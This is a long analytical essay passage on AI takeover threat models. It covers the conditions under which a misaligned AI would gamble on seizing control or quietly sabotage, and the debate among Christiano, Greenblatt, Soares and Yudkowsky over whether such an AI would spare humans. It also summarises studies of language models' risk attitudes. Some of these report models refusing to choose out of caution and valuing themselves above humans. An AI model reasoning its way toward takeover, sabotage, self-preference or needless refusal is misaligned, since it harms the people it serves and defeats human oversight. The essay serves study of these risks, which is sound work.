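With the function Thornley and MacAskill recommend, the AI also has no reason to become bolder when a gamble is repeated or when it gets richer. It values one coin flip for $100 at about $38 and ten independent flips at exactly ten times that. Many other cautious agents would refuse a favourable gamble once but accept it a thousand times, because their luck would even out.

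This shows that an AI with exactly these preferences could keep them after reflection. A trained AI would have them only approximately, alongside many others, and might resolve conflicts among them in a way its developers did not expect. Thornley and MacAskill accept that real AIs could only approximate the ideal, but think this would be true of any preferences and so would not give an AI a particular reason to abandon caution.

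### One unbounded goal among many

Yudkowsky expects training to produce AIs with many untidy goals. He argues that if an AI had a hundred, at least one would probably have no limit in space, time or effort, because training would have to add a limit as extra machinery. The AI could always satisfy that goal a little better by using more energy, which would be reason enough to build a Dyson sphere around the Sun.

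Whether it would also be reason enough to gamble on a takeover depends on how much that one goal is worth. Let m be the share of the value of full control that comes from the linear goal. If the status quo satisfies all the other goals and does almost nothing for this one, v(s) is about 1 − m, and the AI attempts a takeover if

p(1 − wL) > 1 − m.

If m is 0.01 and the AI doesn't care about people, it needs a better than 99% chance of success to try to take control. With the same m, if L is 1 and w is 0.02, it doesn't try even when it is certain to win. Its concern for people has to outweigh only the linear goal, because it already gets everything else it values under the status quo.

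Mallen considers an AI with 90% inexpensive preferences and 10% ambitious ones. He warns that satisfying the inexpensive ones would essentially leave an ambitious AI, though one much more afraid of getting caught. By the inequality above, this AI would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 90%. If developers had left its inexpensive preferences unmet, and it expected to satisfy them after winning, it would have accepted a much lower chance of success. Satisfying the inexpensive preferences would still do little to prevent quiet sabotage that the AI was almost sure to get away with, because its ambitious preferences would determine what it did in those cases.

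However, one goal in a hundred need not account for a hundredth of the value. Suppose an AI values x dollars at

(1 − e^(−0.01x)) + x / 1,000,000,000.

The first part is Forethought's function and the second is a very weak linear goal. At $100,000, the linear goal adds only 0.0001, and the AI would behave just like a risk-averse one. At $1 billion it adds 1, the most the first part can provide. At $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, it adds 100,000. A one in 100,000 chance of gaining that much would be worth as much to the AI as any wage.

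On the scale of galaxies, this AI values resources almost linearly, and m is almost exactly 1. It would still gamble if it also gave human survival a fixed value ten times that of the best possible wage. For m to be 0.01, the linear goal would have to be so weak that owning the universe added only about a hundredth as much value as a satisfactory wage. There is no obvious reason training would produce that. It could happen if the AI settled conflicts between its drives by giving each a fixed share of influence, but if it simply adds up its goals, Yudkowsky is right that one unbounded goal is enough to make it gamble.

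The AI's behaviour while it had few resources would give no warning of what it would do with more. Yudkowsky makes this point about unambitious people. They have never had the option of ruling the universe, so their apparent lack of interest is weak evidence of what they would do if offered it.

### How language models choose between gambles

The newest AI models do not respond to risk much like the ones Thornley and MacAskill want. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI models play a game in which they chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as equivalent to about 7.6 sure tokens. GPT-5.1 valued it at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral on their scale.

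The researchers attribute the change to newer models being more likely to calculate each option's average payoff and choose the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol often did so whatever the prize was, even when the scenario involved legal or moral constraints. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. The researchers worry that models are heading for extremes, with some refusing too much and others stubbornly risk-neutral.

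Other work suggests that different kinds of training push models' attitudes to risk in different directions. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training them to be helpful, honest and harmless made them more averse to risk. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) report that reasoning models made more consistent choices than ordinary conversational models and were less affected by wording, and that training in mathematical reasoning seemed to be a key cause. If companies continue to train models heavily on mathematics, risk-neutral choices may become more common unless developers counteract them.

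A model that picks the option with the higher average payoff in a game about tokens may just be doing arithmetic, so these results don't show that the models want cosmic resources. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, and they warn that choices in lotteries may not predict what a model would do as an agent with real opportunities to break rules.

Developers can train models to be more cautious. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang and colleagues trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested them on imaginary prizes far larger than the world economy. In these tests, the language model Qwen3-8B chose the safe, cooperative option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% after training with the best methods. The researchers conclude that the caution does not yet carry over consistently enough to be a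 reliable failsafe. Caution that fails in almost a third of cases would be a poor safeguard, since a model might have many chances to rebel.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described the desired character instead of showing the model worked examples. They wrote a short first-person statement that included the line "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to behave as if the statement were always in front of them. They then changed the form of the test, for instance by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely" or asking the model to act through a tool.

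For two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice about 90% and 95% of the time in these altered tests, compared with 46–57% for versions trained directly on gambles. For two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. One character-trained Gemma model became so cautious that it turned down every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate reward, which might make long-term schemes less attractive to them but could also make them worse at long projects.

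Tests with enormous imaginary prizes could reveal a weak linear goal that tests with small sums would miss, if the model answered as it would act. An AI that wanted galaxies and understood the purpose of the test would have a strong reason to choose the modest payment. Forethought hopes that developers could instil caution before an AI could pretend in this way, and cites an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. The experiment shows that models can learn this behaviour quickly, but an AI could learn to give cautious answers just as quickly without wanting less.

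## The argument that sparing humans is too cheap to refuse

An AI's caution about gambles would not protect people once it had taken control. Their survival would then depend on how much the AI was willing to give up for them. Christiano, Shulman and Greenblatt all think that a very small concern for people could be enough for it to spare them. The argument has four premises.

1. By sparing humans, the AI would lose only a tiny share, c, of what it could otherwise have, perhaps a billionth or less.
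2. The AI has some concern for people, so w is greater than zero.
3. w is also greater than c.
4. The AI acts on any concern that matters more to it than what it gives up by acting.

An AI that met all four conditions would let people live, even if it were not kind in any ordinary sense. With a w of one millionth, it would kill everyone to gain slightly more than 20,000 galaxies, but its concern would still be a thousand times a c of one billionth.

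Replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's yearly resources is about $100. He thought most societies would spend far more than that on goals such as protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they were fairly sure did not exist. A billionth would be about $100,000 a year, and it is hard to think of a cause with any following that attracts less. Many human concerns would therefore pass the test in premise 3, though an AI might not resemble people in this way.

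An AI with diminishing returns to resources would not need to care as much about humans to spare them. Its last few galaxies add the least to what it values, so giving up a billionth of its resources would lose it less than a billionth of the value. Diminishing returns also make a takeover less tempting. If two AIs give human survival the same share of value, the one that is harder to tempt into a takeover is therefore also more likely to spare people afterwards.

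Nobody knows what w would be, but a rough idea of its size may be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that w lies between a thousandth and a millionth of a billionth, and that each of the 12 factors of ten in that range is equally likely. If c is a billionth, w is larger than c in six of the 12 cases, a 50% chance. If c is a trillionth, the chance rises to 75%. Making c a thousand times smaller therefore helps, but much less than knowing whether the AI cares about people at all.

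### A billionaire and $77

Some enthusiasts expect superintelligent AIs to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. They reach the same hopeful conclusion without assuming that the AIs care about humans. Their claim relies entirely on c being small, but if w is zero, any positive c is greater than w.

Yudkowsky answered them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* by comparing an AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion. For an AI that had enclosed the Sun, leaving the Earth its sunlight would be like Arnault giving up $77. He can afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to give it to a stranger. The stranger couldn't get the money by selling him an Oreo either, since Arnault can buy biscuits elsewhere for much less.

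Several readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his charitable giving at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77 in question, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky had tried to answer this objection in advance in an addendum. He argued that powerful minds by default give up nothing, however small, for goals in which they have no interest, and he did not deny that Arnault sometimes does good. If Arnault wanted a $77 biscuit, he would buy it, and his desire for it would almost entirely explain the purchase. If he instead spent $77 on each of a series of random goals, he would run out of money before he had funded three billion of them, a negligible fraction of the possible goals.

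Another reader thought the comparison unfair because Arnault has many possible recipients. Giving $77 to everyone alive would take more than $600 billion, over three times what he has. An AI would have only one humanity to spare, and the reader thought Arnault probably would pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. He might, but only because he cared about the aliens, and Yudkowsky was assuming that the AI would not care about humans.

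The price in the analogy is also too high. As one commenter noted, an AI that controlled the reachable universe should compare what it gives up with all of those resources, not with one star's light. By that measure, and using the earlier estimates of delay, a month's pause would be like asking Arnault for $2.80, and a year's pause like asking for $34. The lower price doesn't affect Yudkowsky's point, since someone with no interest in a goal won't pay anything for it.

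### Burning the forests as well as the Sun

Soares argued that an indifferent AI would burn the Earth's forests if they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. The Sun holds vastly more energy than the Earth's plants and animals, but the AI could use both. Soares recalled that a square metre of living matter releases about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day, though he had not checked the figure for years.

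Even if the fuel put the AI ten days ahead, which is generous, it would gain only about a tenth of a galaxy on average. Christiano dismissed the energy in the biosphere as a rounding error compared with the damage that rapid industrial growth would do to the climate. Both can be right, because an indifferent AI would still prefer a tenth of a galaxy to nothing and would have no reason to give it up.

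Soares also thinks one big reason people have not taken cows apart for raw materials is that they cannot yet turn those materials into something more useful than a cow. Horses lost most of their usefulness when cars arrived, and their numbers fell dramatically. The remaining horses survive because some people care about them and like having them around. An AI that could rearrange matter at will could replace people with something more useful to it, so it would keep them only if it liked having them around more than whatever it could make from their atoms.

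In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that almost nobody keeps a pile of forty-one stones at home, although it would take almost no effort, and that most people don't put out sugar for the nearest anthill. They conclude that an AI would not use even the 800 gigawatts that human bodies run on to keep humans alive unless it cared about that more than about anything else it could do with the power.

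That is a fair statement of the rule in premises 3 and 4, which nobody in this debate disputes. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares joke that a reader might now start keeping forty-one stones just to spite them. If anything, the joke supports the other side, because it shows that a whim is reason enough to do something that takes so little effort. The optimists need the AI to have only the equivalent of a whim about people.

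Christiano made much the same complaint to Soares. He argued that if an AI gains so little by killing people, even a tiny preference for or against their survival would outweigh the gain. He called whether an AI would have such a preference "the crux of the issue" and said that Soares's post did not address it. Soares replied that he had written the post for people who did not yet understand why an indifferent AI would kill them, and had deliberately left out the question of whether an AI would care. His answer to that question is that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

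The stones, the anthill and the $77 therefore refute the claim that the Earth is safe because it is small, but not the claim that the AI will probably care a little. Even if it does care a little, people could still die, because an AI with a w above a billionth might lose more than a billionth by waiting, or might fail to act on its concern.

### An AI in a hurry

The first exception Greenblatt lists in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is impatience, and very little of it is enough to reverse the decision to spare humans. An AI with a w of a millionth would refuse to wait a month if it discounted the future by more than about 0.0012% a year. At a discount of 1% a year, it would wait less than an hour, which is too short to move anyone into a shelter. An AI with the same 1% discount and a w of a thousandth would barely accept a month's wait.

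An AI could have reason to hurry without being impatient by nature. Suppose it thought that, until it had spread beyond the solar system, it ran a 1% chance each year of losing everything to an accident or a rival. A month's delay would extend that danger by a month, and it would lose about as much on average as the AI with a 1% discount. Greenblatt notes that several preferences could produce this kind of behaviour, and that not all of them are well described as impatience.

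He gives no separate probability for this exception; his 20% covers impatience, industrial races and neglect together. Christiano mentioned impatience as one of several unhelpful preferences an AI might have, and thought such preferences were more likely than complete indifference to cause human extinction.

### Racing against rivals

A pause is far more damaging to an AI that is racing other AIs, and Christiano thought such a race was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. In the earlier example of two equal AIs that each double their industry every week, an AI that paused for half an hour would lose about a thousandth of its eventual share. Even an AI with a w of a thousandth would therefore not pause for much longer than that.

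In principle, the rivals could solve this by agreeing to pause. If both paused for a month, they would lose less than one galaxy between them on average, and their shares would stay the same. If only one of them cared about people, it could offer the other a whole galaxy in return for pausing, and both would be better off by their own standards. But each would have to trust the other to stop, or be able to check. An AI with a secret factory on the far side of the Moon could double its industry four times during a four-week pause.

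AIs that could make such agreements might also agree to leave people out. One commenter suggested that several AIs could divide up the universe and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Another pointed out that the colonial powers fought each other constantly and still conquered nearly everyone else. These are good reasons to doubt that having many AIs would keep humans in power, but weaker reasons to expect everyone to die, since even one participant with w above c would have a motive to propose sparing humans, and the others would lose almost nothing by agreeing.

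Soares told Christiano that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, and suspected that they disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive lead. Without such fights, one of the optimists' main worries disappears. If one AI wins quickly, protecting people also requires a shorter delay, which Christiano estimates at perhaps hours or days. The pessimistic conclusion would then depend almost entirely on the claim that the AI does not care about living people.

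### Wishes that never reach the top of the list

An AI might care enough about humans to spare them and still fail to act on that concern. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because companies select AIs strongly for capability, which disfavors most obvious kinds of irrationality.

One LessWrong commenter thought an AI would almost certainly neglect humans, because it would lose more resources by thinking about them than by feeding them. The commenter argued that even working out how much sunlight to leave would use computing worth more than the sunlight. People would also complicate every plan that had to account for them, just as adding a second arm to a pendulum makes its motion far harder to predict. The commenter expected these losses to affect all of the AI's computations.

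This seems plausible for plans that involve the Earth and its surroundings in the first months, but it is hard to see why it would apply to later plans for more distant places. Once people were in shelters, or the AI had set aside the Earth and enough sunlight, it could plan the settlement of billions of galaxies without taking humans into account again. An extra week of planning would lose it only about four parts in a trillion of the resources it could reach.

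Levin's more troubling objection is that the AI might not weigh up galaxies at all. He observes that when AIs defy people today, it is usually because they have lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or consciously malicious persona, and he expects some of this to persist in more advanced systems. In his example, the result of a physics experiment upends an AI's whole understanding of the world, and it tries to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. An AI that could defeat humanity would presumably have to plan competently for a long time, which is evidence against a permanent breakdown. But one brief lapse after it had won would be enough to kill everyone, and neither w nor c would help predict it.

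### Too many good causes

An AI might also care a little about a huge number of other things. If it divided a thousandth of its resources equally among all its small concerns, humanity's share would be enough for a month's delay if there were fewer than 60 million concerns, and enough to give up a full billionth of its resources for humans if there were fewer than a million. An AI that had learned from everything people have ever written might well care slightly about more than a million things.

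A commenter under *The Sun is big* illustrated this with a speech by an imaginary future model, GPT-100, to humans begging it for their planet. If it gave them an Earth, GPT-99 would want one too, then GPT-98, and so on. It also found the hominids who invented fire and language more impressive than the humans who built AI. At the end of the speech, it spent the energy on GPT-89, which was struggling. Others replied that humans have a special claim because they built the first AIs, or because they already exist and the AI has to decide what to do with them.

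Other claims would crowd out humanity's only if they used up the same resources. Earlier models would not need a planet, since they could run on computers anywhere. An AI that left the Earth intact for the sake of people would also save whales, rainforests and anything else it cared about there, without adding to the delay. Greenblatt guesses that it would still lose less than a billionth of cosmic resources.

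Sheltering humans would not protect other animals that an AI might care about. One reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI that cared about humans no more than about whales or chimpanzees would need far more resources to protect them all, because it would have to deal with whole ecosystems. Greenblatt thought it natural for an AI to care more about human preferences than those of other beings. The reader replied that even a lesser concern for animals would add a lot to the resources needed, because there are so many of them.

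The optimists have not estimated the probability of this exception. Greenblatt's 35% estimate that AIs will intrinsically care enough partly accounts for it, since he gave that figure in reply to a commenter who had raised the problem of competing concerns.

### Other plans for the Earth

If small wishes decide what happens to the Earth, some of those wishes may be bad for its inhabitants. An AI might slightly want to make the planet beautiful, save its ecosystems, maximise the share of its population that obeys the law, or create as much rewarding work as possible for a personal assistant. A commenter who listed examples like these asked why the AI would act on its small wish to preserve people rather than one of the others.

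Greenblatt replied that an AI could use the Earth for something else and still keep humans alive, since housing them elsewhere would take few resources. This reply doesn't cover an AI that slightly prefers a world without humans, because it cannot satisfy that preference and spare them too. Christiano accepted this, saying that a tiny preference either way would decide the matter, and he included AIs that "may just not like humans very much" among the dangers. If an AI had a w of a millionth but also valued the absence of humans at two millionths, it would kill them however small c was.

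Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill people, and he puts the chance that such a wish causes many deaths at 8% and the chance that it causes extinction at 4%. The wish might arise because humans are so prominent in an AI's training that it picks up a crude goal about them. It might also result from bargaining, if another agent threatened to harm humans as leverage. He doubts that an AI would have such a wish mainly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than hostility toward the people alive now.

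That reason could also count against kindness. A wish to protect the people who happen to be alive is as specific as a wish to harm them, and an AI might lose both on reflection. Greenblatt could answer that he expects AIs to respect the preferences of any intelligent beings that already exist, including humans. If so, his optimism depends on AIs acquiring that general attitude, and a fondness for humans in particular that they picked up in training would be less reliable.

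### Greenblatt's estimates

In his notes, Greenblatt estimated a probability of about 85% that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own concern or from payment by other agents. He put the chance that such a motive would not be enough at around 20%, so the chance that it exists and is enough is 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%. He then lowered the 20% to 15% to allow for a 30% chance that the motive would be large, which would probably overcome most of the obstacles.

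Some AIs might also not want rapid industrial growth, which makes human survival slightly more likely. He estimated a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. He expected it to kill about 30% of people on average.

The takeover itself could also kill many people. Greenblatt guessed that if industry did not cause extinction, the fighting and its aftermath would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. After also accounting for AIs that actively want to kill people, he put the overall chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people would die on average, so the expected death toll is around half of everyone alive.

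The argument that sparing humans would take few resources affects only part of this total. Even if AIs always had a small motive to spare humans, and it always stopped industry from killing anyone, Greenblatt's remaining figures would still imply that a takeover kills between a quarter and a third of humanity on average. If AIs never had such a motive, he thinks nearly everyone would die.

In the discussion that followed, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. Replacing the 15% in his original calculation with 25% raises the overall chance of extinction given a takeover to nearly a third.

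In the same comment, Greenblatt separated the AI's own concern, which he put at 35%, from payment by others. He thought it 75% likely that payment would give AIs enough reason to keep people alive, if they cared about such deals and nobody paid more for a different outcome. For someone who doesn't trust payment to work, his revised numbers would leave about a 28% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

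### How much weight the numbers can bear

These are personal judgements, not based on any experiment or record of past takeovers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to work out the odds of AI killing off humanity. Insiders often summarise their guesses as a single number, p(doom), but even its meaning is unclear. One commenter under Soares's post could not tell whether it meant the chance of misaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of any generally bad outcome.

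Greenblatt's estimates have changed considerably without new data. In 2023 he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people. After thinking a bit more, he said it felt more like a third, and then he edited it down to 20%. The estimates below all assume that a takeover happens, but they measure different things.

| Who | Estimate, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2023, at first | 50% chance that more than 99% of people die |
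| Greenblatt, 2023, revised | 40% chance that more than half die; 20% chance that more than 99% die |
| Christiano, 2023 | about a 50% chance that billions die |
| Greenblatt, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* | 50% of people die on average; 25% chance of extinction |
| Levin, 2026 | 89% of people die on average |

Levin's figure is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view than to Greenblatt's, although he thinks AI will most likely kill very few people. Without assuming a takeover, he gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of the population and a 29% chance that it leaves humanity extinct or reduced to a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. Like Greenblatt, he doesn't think the difference between their estimates should change what most people do about the risk.

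The widest disagreement is over whether the AI would care at all. Christiano could imagine lowering his probability that an AI would care a bit to 50%, but not to 10%. A reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AIs would spare people because of preferences acquired in training at about 1%, and could not go above 10–15% even after adding every kind of trade. If the reader's figures are right, the obstacles that might stop a caring AI from acting on its concern hardly matter, because AIs would rarely care in the first place.

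Christiano's 50% is his estimate of the chance that billions of people die if AI takes over, not the overall chance that they die. He separately put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans built at about 15%, and said it would be more like 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. He has since become more worried about losing control. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, and warned that "most people could die". That warning makes a takeover seem nearer, but it is consistent with his earlier view that the chance of a takeover killing billions is about even.

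## Whether an AI's small concern would reach living humans

An AI spares people when w is greater than c, but w measures only what the AI would give up to have actual humans alive and well. An AI could devote 20 galaxies to something it regarded as human welfare and still have a w of zero, if its idea of welfare left out the people alive at the time or gave them lives they would never accept. Christiano and Soares argued about this possibility at length in 2023, and it accounts for much of their disagreement about whether a takeover would kill everyone.

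### Kindness to whoever happens to exist

Christiano started with how people treat weaker creatures. He thinks people care a little about whether actual cows get what cows want. Someone who only enjoyed the sight of cows would gladly replace them with prettier cow-shaped objects. People kill cows to get something else they want, but Christiano doesn't think they would do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He guessed that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents happened to exist, with only a small part of that going to cows.

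Christiano took Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% confident that an AI would be less than a trillionth kind in this sense. He estimated that humans, the only intelligent species we know of, are more than a million times kinder than that. A single example is weak evidence, but he thought it was better than abstract guesses about what minds in general tend to want.

Untidy preferences also give a mind many chances to be slightly kind. Suppose an AI had 1,000 separate drives, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being a drive to help existing creatures. The chance that at least one of them would be is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each drive controlled a thousandth of the AI's resources, one drive to help would control a million times as much as it needed to give people a billionth of the total. But the 63% figure assumes the drives are independent. If they all grew out of the same few features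 of training, the AI would get only a few chances.

Christiano also thought that neither evolution nor training would do much to remove such a small amount of kindness. A creature that spent a trillionth of its effort on others would lose too little for natural selection to act on, so whether it had this kindness would depend on accidents in how its mind developed.

People can easily mistake their own quirks for universal ones. For example, they would be wrong to assume that their AIs will like art because humans do. Christiano replied that kindness is different because any species about to build a powerful AI has reason to ask whether it will be kind, so the question doesn't arise from a human quirk.

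Yudkowsky had listed about ten things that made humans kind, including their need to trade favours, their use of empathy to predict one another, and religion. He thought a machine without that history would almost certainly lack kindness. Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that if many separate influences made humans kind, other minds will have influences of their own. AI developers, for example, train models to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the models for seeming kind. He also argued that the sum of many small influences is less likely to be extreme than the effect of a single large one.

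Christiano found one argument against expecting AI kindness compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so they could train out kindness that a simpler mind would have kept. He thought this would happen only if kindness was a disadvantage in training. He accepted that arguments like these should make people less confident of getting a slightly kind AI, but said that a probability near zero "seems like a joke".

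### The many forms of pseudokindness

Soares agreed that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to satisfy the preferences of existing weak agents in exactly the right way. He called this disposition pseudokindness because he thought the word "kindness" carried too much baggage, and he argued that most forms of it would not benefit humans.

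An AI might grant everyone's wishes within some energy budget, in which case only the most careful people would come through alive and well. An AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares thinks that doing right by people would require something like what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He thinks a superintelligence could work this out, but doubts it would care about people's extrapolated volition in particular, when so many other things could count as satisfying their preferences.

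Soares also denied that humans are pseudokind, which would remove Christiano's only example. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it about friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted.

The possibility that an AI would prefer edited humans to real ones is a more serious problem for the optimists than the cosmic resources it could gain by taking control. Keeping edited humans alive would take about the same resources as keeping real ones, so an AI that preferred the edited ones would lose nothing by choosing them. The optimists' argument relies on a tiny preference being enough to decide what an AI does when little is at stake, and a tiny preference for edited humans would be enough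 too.

Christiano replied that ordinary helpers ask the creatures they are helping, and that most people try something else if the creatures hate the proposed help. He thought some utilitarians might "help" a species in a way it considered as bad as murder, but that this was peculiar to utilitarians. He imagined a weaker species, able to talk, wondering whether humans who were about to arrive would kill it. Those humans could avoid killing it without extrapolating anyone's volition, as long as they had some respect for its autonomy and stated wishes.

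Soares worried about a slower process in which the aliens agree to every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. A third participant pointed out that helpers who feared this could leave the aliens alone. Leaving a species alone is a much simpler aim than giving it the future it would choose on reflection. But an AI in the middle of an industrial expansion could leave people alone only by protecting the whole Earth, which would delay it more than any other way of keeping them alive. If it kept people in shelters instead, they would depend on it for everything, and it would have to keep making decisions for them.

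The exchange moved Soares a little. At first he guessed that people would simply end up dead, though he had not tried to quantify his confidence and was not sure he would go above 90%. By the end he thought messy drives might produce preferences about existing agents often enough to give at least a one in 1,000 chance that an AI would keep people and warp them. He was also somewhat persuaded that saying everyone would die could mislead the public if it left out that an AI might store people's brain scans and run them later. He considered adding footnotes about this possibility, but did not find it comforting.

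### Some human values, or all of them faintly

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI that has all human values at a low weight from an AI that has only some of them. The first would use almost all resources for its own projects and the small remainder for exactly what people would want, while the second would use that remainder for something else.

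Their example is an AI that shares every human value except the liking for novelty. It would work out the best possible day and repeat it forever. A billionth of cosmic resources would fill 20 galaxies with repetitions of that day, and half would fill 10 billion. Giving the project more weight would make the mistake larger without correcting it. They don't expect this exact outcome, because engineers who could give an AI every human value except novelty could almost certainly stop it before they had finished.

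Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI with drives resembling curiosity and a wish to conserve nature. Even if these drives seemed humane and reassured observers, the AI might pursue its curiosity without being conscious. It might also preserve humans only after editing them to suit its taste, much as conservationists might preserve nature but remove the mosquitoes that kill children. Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong. The AI might count all life forms nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. They offer these as illustrations and expect reality to be stranger.

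The novelty example assumes that the AI designs the whole future. If an AI wanted only to let people run their own planet, its taste for novelty wouldn't matter, because the people would have their own. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the AI's other wishes would distort this one. Whether they are right depends on how an AI's drives combine. In the earlier example of a merger between two AIs, the one that cared about people kept its concern intact because it had bargained specifically for human survival. A single mind that blends its preferences might not preserve such a specific concern.

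### Whether special regard for the living would last

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought an AI might start with a recognisable concern for existing people and lose it by thinking harder. He compared respecting existing weak agents to an ancient concern for the gods in the sky. Someone from that time might find it strange that their descendants did nothing for the gods, but the descendants would not feel they had given up any of their values, only that they had stopped thinking in those terms. Habryka expects the concepts of "agent", "existing" and "preferences" to break down in the same way, and in different directions for different minds.

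He said that he himself, on reflection, might well not favour beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over other beings who could exist instead. An AI that kept some concern for humanlike things might direct it towards an idealised human that it found more worth caring about than living people. He speculated that for a language model, this ideal might be a mind much better than any person at producing internet text.

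Christiano saw this as the impartial attitude of a utilitarian, which is rare among people. He did not believe that humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had long enough to think. Another participant argued that agents would avoid reflecting in ways they could foresee leading to something horrifying. That offers some protection against a sudden change in values, but less against the gradual change Habryka described, in which each step seems like an improvement.

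When an AI acts on its concern for humans could matter as much as the values it holds after reflection. Within months of taking control, it would have to decide whether to shelter people, probably long before it had finished examining its values. If it acted on its concern then and bound itself to keep people safe, they could survive even if it later found the commitment outdated. Without such a commitment, its concern could change over time, and people would be safe only as long as it lasted.

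### How language models weigh human lives

These arguments are mostly about all possible minds. In a later discussion, one commenter suggested looking at the minds that companies are likely to build first. Those will probably learn a lot from human writing, and developers will train them to be pleasant, so they might be slightly kind even if the developers get almost everything else wrong. Researchers have started to measure what such models prefer.

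Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to say which state of the world they would prefer, answering only A or B. The researchers asked in both orders and combined the answers. They then assumed that a model's value for each outcome varies from one question to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

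Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability. If two averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time.

Larger models made choices that fitted this pattern more closely. They seldom preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, and in the largest models the chance of such a cycle was below 1%. The fitted values also gave exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. In some cases, the researchers found that models valued themselves above humans.

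If an AI took that last preference literally and added it up over copies of itself, valuing each copy at least as highly as a person, eight billion copies would outweigh everyone alive in its calculation. Running that many copies would take a negligible share of the Sun's energy output. But a model's choice between two sentences does not show that it would add up copies of itself in this way, or that it would act on the total.

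The exchange rates are also less stable than they first appeared. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices, telling them they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or giving them no context. The models could reason at some length before answering. Across more than 1.2 million choices, including separate tests in which the models ranked countries, changing the context affected the answers far more than rewording the question did.

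In the part of the study covering 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories held across contexts, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. A model that treated one life in one region as equal to two in another might treat it as equal to five when writing something else. In the tests on countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings changed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts, while those of the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, did so in 15. Five models provide only thin evidence of a trend, but the results do not suggest that more capable models have more settled values.

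A factor of two or three matters little next to the uncertainty about w, which could lie anywhere within a range of twelve orders of magnitude. The stable results are more encouraging. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3.5 9B had fitted values of 2.91 for saving 60 humans, 2.27 for saving two humans, 1.95 for saving 60 orca whales and −2.16 for saving one cockroach. The negative value puts the cockroach low on the scale and need not mean that the model wanted it dead. The model valued saving two people more than saving 60 whales, so an AI that kept these priorities would not easily neglect humans in favor of other things it might protect.

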